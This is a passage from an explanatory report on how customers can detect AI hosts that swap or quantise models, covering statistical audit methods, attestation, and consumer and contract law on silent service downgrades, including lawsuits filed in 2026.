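5. The distance between the models is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.

In an invented example with three-word texts, the reference model writes "the red cat" and "the red dog", and the host's model writes "the old dog" and "one old dog". The two reference texts match in two positions, and so do the two host texts. The four mixed pairs match in 1, 0, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If all four texts came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero on average. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the tester can shuffle the texts between the two groups, as in log-probability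 tracking.

With ten continuations per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a set of altered models that included 4-bit and 8-bit versions. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference few buyers would care about. It nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected one between two Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

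Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They counted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version as genuine, and 11 endpoints matched neither. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Testing even the most expensive endpoint cost less than a dollar for each set of prompts.

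A failed test doesn't show that a host swapped the model or rounded its weights. Perplexity's continuations varied less than the reference model's, which a different sampling setting could explain. A failed test also doesn't show that the answers were worse. On programming problems, a larger distance between the host's outputs and the reference model's tended to go with a larger difference in accuracy, but distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that difference.

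A pass also needs careful interpretation. Together passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed a relevant shortcut, in its case quantisation. The audited endpoints may have run at full precision, or the test may have missed the rounding. Liang also co-founded Together, though he did the work at Stanford and, according to the paper, no audited company knew of it before publication.

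### One answer per question

A dishonest host might notice a customer who sends the same 25 prompts ten times each. The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues published in June 2025, sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary prompts from real conversations.

The tester again needs the published weights, but runs most of the computation on their own machine. For each of 100 prompts, the local model generates 100 answers and the host's model generates one. The tester then uses the local model to score how surprising each of the 101 answers is. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens. The host's answer gets a position among the local ones, from 0 for the least surprising to 1 for the most.

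If the host runs the same model, each answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, so over 100 prompts about ten answers should fall in each tenth. A quantised model chooses slightly different tokens, so its answers cluster in some part of the scale. A standard statistical test then shows whether the clustering is too strong to be chance.

Zhu and colleagues gave their test and model equality testing 100 requests each. They also let the simulated host cheat on only some requests, from none to all of them, and averaged the chance of detection over all these shares:

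| Model and precision | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

These averages understate how well the tests catch a host that quantises everything, because they include hosts that hardly cheat. Even so, 100 requests are too few to test Gemma reliably. At 8 bits, the detection rates for Gemma and Mistral are close to the 5% false alarm rate. This matters less because rounding the weights to 8 bits rarely reduces quality much.

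The two tests mostly gave the same results on real services. Both showed that Llama 3.2 3B at the hosts Nebius and Novita differed from the published weights. Their results differed for Mistral 7B on a service run by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Model equality testing flagged it every time, while the rank-based test seldom did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. Restoring the space reduced the rate at which model equality testing flagged the model from 100% to 21%.

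Zhu and colleagues did not try the rank-based test against a host that knows the method and uses the genuine model to answer the prompts most likely to expose it. The tester also needs a machine that can run the model 10,000 times, which is easy for a model with 3 billion weights but expensive for one with several hundred billion.

### Questions on the border

Neither test is practical for hourly checks. Log-probability tracking is cheap enough, but it requires probabilities that most endpoints don't return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes from the output text alone.

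The method uses the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. The model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score ÷ temperature). Suppose two tokens are tied at a score of 10.00, far ahead of all others, so each appears half the time. A small change to the weights then lowers one score to 9.99. At the usual temperature of 1, the other token appears 50.25% of the time, and a tester would need a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, dividing by the temperature turns the gap of 0.01 into 10, and the other token appears 99.995% of the time. Three or four samples are usually enough to detect the change.

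The tester therefore looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied for the highest score, called border inputs. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round the scores, and small variations in a busy server's arithmetic then decide which token is chosen. The tester sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then collects 50 answers to each of five of these prompts as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. If a prompt that used to get two different answers now always gets the same one, the model has probably changed.

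Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models at 34 companies, and found border inputs on 78% of the endpoints. The search failed completely on Amazon's versions of the two gpt-oss models, because Amazon's responses leave out the reasoning, so a tester can't see the first token the model writes.

In laboratory tests with nine small open models, B3IT ranked an altered model as more likely to have changed than an unaltered one 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that uses only text, a version of model equality testing, reached 88% at $67 a year. Running benchmarks continuously costs far more. DailyBench, which did so on five APIs, ended after 40 days because of the expense.

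As in the tests of log-probability tracking, none of the altered models in the B3IT tests was quantised, so there is no figure for 4-bit rounding. B3IT would probably detect such rounding easily, because it still ranked the models correctly 87% of the time after a single step of retraining, which changes the weights far less than 4-bit rounding does.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. The host Together had announced one of them in its public changelog. From 29 January 2026, it answered requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B, a larger model. The other seven changes have no confirmed explanation, though similar replacements may account for two.

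Like log-probability tracking, B3IT compares a service only with its own past and can't tell a repair from a downgrade.

### Gateways that mix models

A seller who replaces the model on only some requests is harder to catch, because most of the answers are genuine. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proposes a test for such mixtures, called IRIS. The tester gives the model a task that language models do badly, such as writing 16 random zeros and ones. Each model's output has its own patterns, and may favour certain openings or switch too often between the two digits.

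To use IRIS, the tester first collects random strings from a service known to be genuine, such as the maker's own API, and from models that a cheat might substitute. The tester then trains a program to distinguish the genuine model's strings from the others. The program scores each new string by how untypical it is of the genuine model, and a string that scores above a set threshold counts as a "tell". IRIS doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it also works for closed models that a gateway resells.

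The share of tells gives an estimate of how many requests the seller diverts. Suppose that 5% of the genuine model's strings are tells, as are 75% of the substitute's, and that the gateway produces 26%. Then

diverted share = (26% − 5%) ÷ (75% − 5%) = 30%.

Zhang and colleagues simulated dishonest gateways by mixing real answers from 17 commercial models. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the cheating in 85% of trials when 30% of requests were diverted, in 67% when 20% were diverted, and in only 30% when 10% were diverted. Even a 30% chance of detection would be more than enough to deter the steady host in the earlier example, for whom cheating on a tenth of requests stopped being profitable at a 0.175% monthly chance, provided someone runs the audit. IRIS also wrongly accused an honest seller in 1.7% of trials, so customers should repeat a failed audit before they leave.

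These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because IRIS could not separate them well enough. Many of the excluded pairs were of closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini or two sizes of Qwen3. A seller who wanted to save money without attracting attention would substitute one such model for the other.

IRIS can also detect a 4-bit version of a model, at least when the model is small. For Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, 42% of the 4-bit version's strings were tells. If the seller sends a tenth of requests to that version, each request has about a 4% chance of returning one of its tells. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 72 requests then give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

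That calculation is too optimistic, because the genuine model also produces tells. If it does so 5% of the time, 72 requests to an honest seller will almost certainly include one. The tester therefore has to distinguish a rate of 8.7% from one of 5%, which takes about 500 requests for the same reliability. About ten requests are enough to catch a seller who uses the 4-bit version for everything. The signal also grew with model size, and for Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, all of the 4-bit version's strings were tells.

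The results are harder to interpret on real services. Zhang and colleagues compared hosts of the same three open models on OpenRouter and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The exception was a pair of hosts that both ran Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits. DeepInfra's 4-bit DeepSeek V3 was easy to tell apart from another host's 8-bit version. But two hosts that both advertised Mistral Nemo at 8 bits were even easier to tell apart, so something other than the advertised precision must have caused the difference. Mistral's own service differed from all three other hosts in the comparison.

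The test is designed to ignore changes in temperature and reasoning effort, on the grounds that a gateway that bills by the token gains nothing from them. On a flat monthly subscription, though, the seller saves money when the model uses fewer reasoning tokens. OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking was a change of this kind. API customers can often detect such a cut without statistics by recording how many reasoning tokens they are billed for. App subscribers can time the answers, but a faster server would also shorten the wait.

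### Without a reference copy

How much a tester can prove depends mainly on what they can compare the model's answers with. For an open model, they can use the published weights as the reference, much as the Trial of the Pyx used the trial plate. For a closed model sold through a gateway, they can use the maker's own API. A customer who buys directly from the maker can use only the model's past answers.

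Such a customer can find out when a closed model changed, but can't tell from the test whether the maker promised the version before the change or the one after. The earlier version may have been the faulty one. For example, a sensitive monitor would have raised an alarm after Anthropic's engineers fixed the sampling code in September 2025, because the answers had improved.

To tell whether a change made the model worse, the customer needs graded questions. The customer can sensibly use a cheap monitor as the alarm and run the expensive benchmark only when the alarm goes off. But the customer must have run the benchmark once before the change, because the old version may no longer be available afterwards. A firm that adopts a closed model could therefore test it on 2,000 questions from its own work on the first day and keep the graded answers. That baseline still doesn't show whether the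 model matched the maker's published results on the first day, because those results come from the maker's own prompts and settings, which the firm often can't reproduce.

Chat apps are harder to test than APIs because a subscriber usually can't set the temperature, and the system prompt affects every answer. A subscriber can still ask the same questions repeatedly, but this is slow.

### When the seller recognises the tester

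All these tests assume that the tester gets the same service as everyone else. A seller who recognises a test can use the genuine model for it and a cheaper one for other customers, just as a mint master could put only his best coins into the pyx, the box of coins set aside for testing.

Benchmark questions are the easiest to recognise, since most of them are public. The strange requests that the cheaper tests rely on also stand out, because hardly any real customers ask for 16 random digits or send single random tokens at temperature zero. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple filter to spot their own requests. It caught all 13 plain ones and three of four that they had reworded, for instance as a task of sorting users into two groups.

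They had more success hiding the random digits in a longer answer, as part of a line from a device's log. A filter for bare strings of zeros and ones missed all of these, and IRIS could still identify the model. The tester can also ask for a few random digits at the start of an answer to a real task. A seller would then need software that understands the purpose of each request, and the researchers admit that IRIS has no reliable defence against that.

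The rank-based test is harder for a seller to detect because its prompts look like normal traffic. But a seller could recognise a well-known auditor's account, payment card or network address. To avoid this, auditors can use ordinary accounts or ask customers to contribute answers they have already received.

Even an honest seller may treat the tester differently from other customers. In August 2025 Anthropic's router tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so a tester who used one long session would probably have seen either no faults or faults throughout. IRIS has the same difficulty. Its power fell from nearly 100% to 77% when Zhang and colleagues simulated a gateway that diverted requests in runs of about 16. Testers should spread their requests over many sessions and days.

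### Proof from the seller

Sellers can avoid this guessing by proving which model ran. The most practical method is attestation, which relies on secure hardware. The chip runs the model in a sealed part of its memory that even the host's staff can't read or alter. Before the model starts, the chip computes a hash of the weights and software, which is a short code that changes completely if a single weight changes. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published by the model's maker.

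Attestation partly makes up for the missing reference copy. A maker can publish a closed model's hash on release day without revealing any weights. If the hash is the same a year later, the customer knows the weights are too. Any rounding of the stored weights changes the hash, including the 8-bit rounding that statistical tests mostly miss.

But the hash covers only what is inside the sealed memory. A host could load the right weights and round the KV cache, so the hash has to include the serving software too. The hash then changes with every bug fix, and somebody has to judge whether the new software is as good as the old. A router outside the sealed memory could also send some requests to another machine, so the customer needs proof with each answer, not just once a month. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

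Cryptographic proofs don't require this trust. The seller first commits to a set of weights by publishing a code for them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced the result, and the customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. These proofs are slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. Proof systems have become faster since then, but a large language model has about a thousand times as many weights and makes a new prediction for every token.

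Letting an auditor repeat some of the work takes less computation. In a method called TOPLOC, the host stores short codes for the intermediate results of its calculations. An auditor who has the weights can later run the same text through the model and check the results against the codes. Small differences between chips barely affect the codes, but changing the model, prompt or precision does affect them. The auditor's run is much faster than the original because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to write a new one token by token.

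Chauvin and colleagues mention a similar method, Token-DiFR, in which the auditor runs the genuine model starting from the same random numbers that the host uses to choose tokens. If the host is serving the genuine model, the auditor's copy should choose almost exactly the same tokens. Both methods suit open models best, because the maker of a closed model would have to give the weights to an auditor it trusts.

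All of these proofs need the seller's cooperation, and sellers with something to hide have the least reason to cooperate. Customers could treat a refusal as a bad sign, but only if enough honest sellers provide proofs that refusing is unusual.

A proof that covers only the weights would also have missed most of the documented downgrades by makers. Anthropic's weights were intact in August 2025, when its sampling code dropped the most probable token, and in spring 2026, when Claude Code kept deleting the model's reasoning.

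## What contracts and consumer law already require

A customer who concludes from a test that a model has got worse can claim money back only if the seller broke a promise or the law. AI companies promise little about quality in their contracts. Consumer law gives customers some further protection, more in the EU than in the United States, where the first lawsuits over AI subscriptions are at an early stage.

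### What the sellers' terms promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their consumer services "as is", a standard phrase meaning that the seller does not guarantee quality. In their terms, both companies also warn that answers may be wrong and reserve the right to change the service. *Class Action Complaint* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the small print on Anthropic's sales page: "Price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion." Read literally, such terms would let a company serve a weaker model under the same name the day after a customer subscribes.

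Cloud companies guarantee that a service will be available. Amazon promises Bedrock customers 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, and credits them with at least a tenth of the charges if it falls short. It counts only requests that return an error as failures, so wrong answers do not affect the uptime figure. Customers would have received no credit for most of the documented downgrades, because the services kept responding.

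Sellers can fairly decline to guarantee quality, since it depends on the task and even a good model makes mistakes. But they could guarantee something narrower, such as fixed weights or a minimum precision under a given name. Anthropic's documentation comes close with its guarantee about the weights behind a model ID. Whether a customer can enforce such a statement depends on the contract. OpenAI's business terms have included a warranty that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, so a firm could argue that altering a "snapshot" breaks the contract. An employee's comment on Hacker News is a much weaker basis for a claim. Business contracts also commonly cap damages at about a year's fees, which may be far less than the customer lost.

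Under the sales law of nearly every US state, a seller who makes a specific claim about a product generally has to deliver what it promises, even if the contract says the product is sold "as is". Legislators wrote that law for goods, though, and courts disagree about how far it covers software that customers use online. If it does apply, a host that advertises a model at 8-bit precision and runs it at 4-bit has probably broken it. A host that gives only the model's name can argue that it never described the precision.

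### When a downgrade is deceptive under US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It set out its test in a policy statement of 1983, which has three parts:

1. The seller says something, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
2. The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
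3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone, so in principle the test also covers accidents.

Suppose a host sells Llama 3.3 70B under its plain name, next to Meta's test results, but runs a 4-bit version that fails at multi-step mathematics. The host has said nothing false about precision. The case against it is that the name and the results together imply the quality Meta measured, which makes the host's silence a half-truth. Without the results, the case is weaker. In its 1984 International Harvester decision, the FTC held that complete silence usually isn't deceptive, but it found that the company had acted unfairly by not warning that its tractors could spray hot fuel when someone opened the tank.

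A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Buyers can hardly avoid a downgrade they can't see. The host would probably dispute the other two conditions, arguing that most customers lost little and that cheaper computing kept the price down.

Whether a seller's silence is misleading can also depend on who is buying. When a seller aims at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the offer. A programmer who picks hosts on a gateway may know that many of them quantise, while a subscriber to a chat app has probably never heard of quantisation, so the same silence could mislead the subscriber but not the programmer.

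In this legal sense, a claim is material if it is likely to affect the buyer's decision. A three-point drop on a test is good evidence that buyers would have cared, but the law doesn't require a drop of that size, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. When Perplexity's app displayed the name of a model that had not written the answer, subscribers had chosen that model by name, so nobody would need to measure how much worse the substitute was. A swap can therefore be material even if quality stays the same.

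The FTC has already treated an AI product's accuracy as a claim that the seller must be able to support. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general text. A maker's published benchmark scores are similar claims. Courts dismiss vague praise such as "our smartest model" as puffery, which no reasonable buyer takes literally, so a customer who complains about quality is better off citing a specific score. The maker can reply that it measured the score with particular settings and never promised those settings in its app.

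Consumers can't sue under the federal ban, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it much harder for the FTC to win refunds for them. Most private cases therefore rely on state law and on the contract. California's test for misleading advertising is similar to the FTC's. Magistrate judge Alex Tse explained in an *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that plaintiffs must show the advertising could mislead a significant portion of the public, or of the consumers it targets, acting reasonably. Judges rarely dismiss a case on this point at the start, because whether an advertisement deceives people is usually a question of fact.

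### Three lawsuits of 2026

Tse's order concerns one of three proposed class actions that subscribers filed in the federal court for northern California in 2026. In a class action, a few customers sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

| Case | Complaint about quality | Complaint about quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn v. Anthropic | None | The Max plans gave less extra usage than advertised | Partly survived a motion to dismiss on 6 November |
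| Pascual v. Anthropic | Claude Code reasoned worse and lost context | Allowances ran out faster | Proposed class action, reported in August |
| Perplexity subscribers | The app sent questions to weaker models | The company cut access to its Deep Research feature | Proposed class action, filed on 17 June |

Kahn's case has progressed furthest, and it concerns only the quantity of usage. Anthropic sold two plans called Max, at $100 and $200 a month, promising "5x or 20x more usage than Pro", its $17–20 plan. In July 2025 the company introduced weekly limits and emailed subscribers an estimate of their weekly hours with the model Sonnet 4. Pro subscribers could expect 40 to 80 hours, subscribers to the $100 plan 140 to 280, and subscribers to the $200 plan 240 to 480. (The hours can exceed the 168 in a week because people run several sessions at once.) Subscribers received only the figures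 for their own plan. Kahn compared the figures and found that the estimates for the Max plans were 3.5 and 6 times those for Pro.

Anthropic also advertised the $200 plan as a 50% saving. At the lower estimates, an hour cost about 12 cents on Pro, 16 cents on the $100 plan and 19 cents on the $200 plan, so the most expensive plan also had the highest hourly price. The emails were almost eleven months old when Kahn sued, which weakens them as evidence, and they covered only one model in full.

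Anthropic answered that the multiples applied to each five-hour session. It argued that the terms clearly referred to sessions and would not have misled a reasonable consumer (Mealey's *Anthropic*, 2026). It also told the court that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to the Law360 headline *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading". Subscribers pay by the month, so they could reasonably expect 20 times as much usage in a month. An asterisk on the sales page led only to a statement that limits applied. The judge objected that the explanation about sessions was two hyperlinks away from the main sales pages (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). By the same reasoning, a passage inside a 319-page system card, where Anthropic first described Fable's hidden safeguards, would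 be a poor defence against a claim about quality.

The claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation will go ahead. So will a claim by a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act. Tse rejected Anthropic's argument that a Claude subscription is neither a good nor a service under that act. Kahn's own claim under the act failed for now because he had not shown that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Many people who would notice a decline in a programming tool use it for work, so they may face the same obstacle.

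Tse dismissed claims under two other California laws, on unfair business practices and false advertising. According to Constantin, Tse also rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods. That ruling matters for complaints about mid-month changes in quality, because it suggests that a seller's general freedom to change the service has some legal weight unless it conflicts with a definite promise. "20x" is a definite promise, but "Opus 4.6" is much less definite, so a plaintiff would first have to establish what the name promised.

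It is still undecided whether Anthropic misled anyone, because at this stage the judge must assume that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend their complaint, and otherwise Anthropic must answer it by 16 December. Meanwhile, the company has replaced the $200 plan with one called Ultra, advertised as ten times Pro's weekly capacity. The new multiple is half as large, but Anthropic now states the period it applies to.

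Isabelo Pascual's suit is more directly about quality. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes his complaint that Anthropic kept charging full price while the faults of spring 2026 made Claude Code worse and tighter limits made allowances run out faster at busy hours. The proposed class covers people who subscribed directly between 4 March and 6 May. On 6 May Anthropic raised the limits and dropped the busy-hours rule, but according to the suit it refunded nobody for the weeks before.

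Anthropic can point out that it reset everyone's limits as compensation and that its terms never promised faultless service. It may also argue that it gave notice of some changes. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had announced two of them in its public changelog. That argument would not cover the deletion bug, which was unannounced.

Pascual has an advantage that most customers lack, because Anthropic published what went wrong, when, and in which models. He still has to put a dollar value on those faults. Someone on the $100-a-month plan paid about $210 over the 64 days of the class period. If a court found that the service was worth 10% less throughout, that person would be owed $21, which is too little to sue over alone but adds up across a large class. If a company's frank account of a fault becomes the main evidence against it, other companies have a reason to disclose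 less.

The suit against Perplexity also mixes the two kinds of complaint. According to the Daily Journal, it concerns the rerouting of questions and alleged cuts to Deep Research, a feature of the company's $20-a-month plan. The two plaintiffs also claim that Perplexity tied customers to fixed terms and then "dramatically" reduced the service partway through (Konnath, 2026, *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*). The fixed term makes the complaint stronger, because these customers couldn't simply leave. The rerouting claim may be the easiest quality claim in the three cases to prove, since the chief executive has admitted the practice.

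### The EU's rules on changing a digital service

European consumers don't have to show that anyone deceived them. EU Directive 2019/770, which member states have applied through their own laws since January 2022, regulates contracts for digital content and services, including ones that people pay for with personal data. Article 19 covers changes that go beyond keeping a service in the condition the contract requires. A seller may make such a change during a subscription only if it meets these conditions:

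1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The directive's preamble mentions a new technical environment, a growing number of users and other important operational reasons.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The seller tells the consumer about it clearly and comprehensibly.
4. If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the seller must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice has to say what will change and when, and explain the consumer's right to leave.

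If a change causes more than minor harm, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the change or of receiving notice of it, whichever comes later. If the seller never gives notice, the 30 days may therefore never begin. The consumer loses this right if the seller lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract. A chat app could do this by leaving the old model in its menu.

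In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Under these rules, an experiment with speed and quality might count as a valid reason for the change if the contract provides for it. OpenAI's 2024 terms for European users listed new technology and the ordinary course of development among the reasons for changing its services, though a court might reject the second as too broad. The price stayed the same, so OpenAI met the cost condition. It did not meet the notice condition, because it told subscribers nothing for 25 days. Their right to leave would depend on how much worse the answers were, judged objectively by what is normal for such a service, and on whether OpenAI still offered the longer thinking time.

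A shortage of computing power could also be a valid reason for a downgrade, since the directive's preamble mentions growing numbers of users. Anthropic's promise never to reduce quality because of demand is stricter than the directive. Even under the directive, a seller that cites demand has to put that reason in the contract and tell its customers about the change. European law therefore allows a seller to debase a model, within limits, only if it does so openly.

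Accidental faults come under a different part of the directive. A digital service must have the quality and performance that consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the seller's public statements, and must keep them throughout the subscription. If it doesn't, the consumer can demand a repair. If that fails, the consumer can get a lower price for the affected period or, if the defect is more than minor, end the contract. These remedies apply even if the seller was not at fault. If a defect appears in a continuous service, the seller has to prove that the service met the standard at the time. This shifts some of the testing to the seller, which has the logs, but the consumer first has to notice a defect.

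The directive protects only consumers. A firm that builds software on a host's API has to rely on its contract, even if a downgrade costs the firm far more than it costs any subscriber.

### Britain, and the next European law

Britain had left the EU before the directive took effect and relies on its Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. If the contract lets the seller modify the content, the modified version must meet the same standards. If content falls short of them, a consumer can ask for a repair and then a price reduction. The act also lists terms that courts may strike out as unfair, including one that lets a seller alter a product's characteristics without a valid reason.

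The British rules reach much the same result as Article 19 but lack its fixed procedure of notice and a 30-day right to leave. It is unclear whether an AI subscription counts as digital content or as a service. The act requires a service to be performed with reasonable care and skill, and it is harder for a customer to show a breach of that standard than to show that a product doesn't match its description. Britain is stricter on enforcement. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, including by omission, without going to court first.

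The European Commission plans to update its consumer rules with a Digital Fairness Act. It finished consulting the public in October 2025, and its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the fourth quarter. The plans focus on manipulative design, addictive features, influencers and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text before it binds anyone, so the 2019 directive remains the relevant law for a silent downgrade.

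### Laws on modified AI models

Quantisation would rarely trigger the rules in the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. Both laws deal with modified models, but legislators wrote these rules to control risk.

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and keep the documents up to date. Anyone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta spent about 7 million chip-hours training Llama 3.1 70B, a third of which is over 2 million. Rounding the weights of a 175-billion-weight model with GPTQ took about four chip-hours. A host that quantises a model therefore uses several hundred thousand times less computing power than the threshold.

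If the maker does the rounding, the guidelines treat the result as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the maker may have to update its documents. It must give these documents to the authorities on request and share some of the information with firms that build on the model, but subscribers don't receive the documents. Another article of the act ensures that people know they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't require anyone to tell them which model it is.

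High-risk uses are an exception. For example, software that ranks job applicants must reach a suitable level of accuracy, and its provider must declare that level in the instructions. If the provider moves the software to a 4-bit model and accuracy falls below the declared figure, the change could count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. These rules are the closest equivalent to a guaranteed fineness for coins, though they cover only a few uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for this kind of software.

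California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Before or when they release a new model of this size, or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, they must publish a report on its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Because it deals with catastrophic risk, a change that only makes a model worse at mathematics probably doesn't qualify. Rounding so coarse that it weakened the model's safeguards would be more likely to qualify. The law doesn't cover companies that only host other companies' models, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

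### Apple's slowed iPhones

In the closest precedent, a product got slower while its name stayed the same. In January 2017 Apple released an iPhone software update that limited the processor's speed on some models when the battery was worn. Old batteries can't always deliver enough power for a sudden burst of work, so phones were switching off without warning. Apple later said that the update improved power management, but did not tell owners that it could slow their phones.

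Owners suspected for years that Apple slowed old phones on purpose, much as users now suspect AI companies of rationing quality. In December 2017 John Poole, whose company makes the Geekbench speed test, plotted scores that iPhone owners had uploaded. Scores for the same model clustered around one value before an iOS update, but further clusters appeared at lower scores afterwards. Within days Apple confirmed that it was limiting the processors. It then apologised and cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29. In spring 2018 it added a screen that showed the battery's condition and let owners switch the limit off.

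The penalties followed over the next three years. Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million in 2018. France's consumer protection agency fined it €25 million in 2020 for misleading consumers by omission, and required it to post a notice about the case on its website for a month. In the United States, Apple settled a class action for up to $500 million and paid $113 million to settle with more than 30 states. Apple did not admit wrongdoing in the American cases, and no trial court ruled on them, so the French and Italian decisions are the better precedents.

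Apple had a respectable motive for slowing its phones, since a slow phone is better than one that dies during a call, but that did not excuse not telling owners. Many who didn't know that a new battery would restore the speed bought a new phone instead, so the omission was clearly material. A company that shortens a model's reasoning to keep its service running under heavy demand could give a similar reason, and its customers could likewise say they would have chosen differently had they known.

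An AI customer is in a weaker position than an iPhone owner was. Apple slowed phones that people had already bought, while most AI subscribers can leave at the end of the month and so have less to recover. iPhone owners had to install an update, which came with notes that could be misleading, but a model on a server can change without an installation or notes. Poole also had scores for the same phones from before and after the update, all from a test that everyone ran in the same way.

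In 2019 Apple gave Britain's Competition and Markets Authority a formal undertaking to tell iPhone owners clearly if a future update materially changed how the software managed their phones' performance. This is the remedy most relevant to AI models, and the authority obtained it without imposing a fine.

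## Disclosure rules and the cases each would catch

An AI company that made a promise like Apple's would have to decide which changes the promise covers, where buyers can read about those changes and what it owes buyers if it breaks the promise. AI companies already use several kinds of label that do part of this.

### Labels that sellers use now

A dated version keeps a model's weights fixed, but the seller can still change much of what surrounds them. Some makers also leave open the possibility of changing the model itself. The Canadian company Cohere warns that "under-the-hood updates to the model" may keep customers from getting repeatable answers. Its code example uses a dated name, command-a-plus-05-2026, and the warning includes no exception for dated names.

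The most ambitious label so far is the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI began attaching to some API answers in November 2023. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) defines it as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced the answer. Customers could use it with a seed, a number that makes the random choice of tokens repeatable. If the same question and seed gave a different answer, they could check whether the fingerprint had changed too. OpenAI expected to update its side of the configuration a few times a year.

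The guide demonstrates this with a request for a short news item about a journey to Mars. OpenAI sent the request five times without a seed, then five times with a seed and the randomness set to zero. The second five answers were much more alike but still included four different versions, even though all ten answers had the same fingerprint.

The fingerprint covers more than a model's name does, because it also changes with the serving configuration. But a new code doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got worse, and customers have to trust OpenAI that an old code means an unchanged service. In the forum post *System Fingerprint is different for the same seed and same model*, a customer who had hoped the code would alert them to changes reported that it kept changing between identical requests. Servers with slightly different configurations could explain that. OpenAI's *Chat*,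 a reference page for developers, now marks the fingerprint as deprecated, which usually means that the company advises against using it and may remove it. OpenAI has also marked the seed as deprecated, but its *Advanced usage* guide still recommends both for tracking changes.

Precision labels give customers concrete information before they buy. OpenRouter lists eleven formats from 4 to 32 bits, plus "unknown", and warns that quantised models may do worse on some prompts. Customers have to turn on the precision filter themselves. Otherwise OpenRouter considers every host and compares them on actual cost, speed, reliability and whether their tool calls are well formed, but not on precision. Each label is also a single value, so it can't show that a host keeps the weights at 16 bits and the cache at 8 bits.

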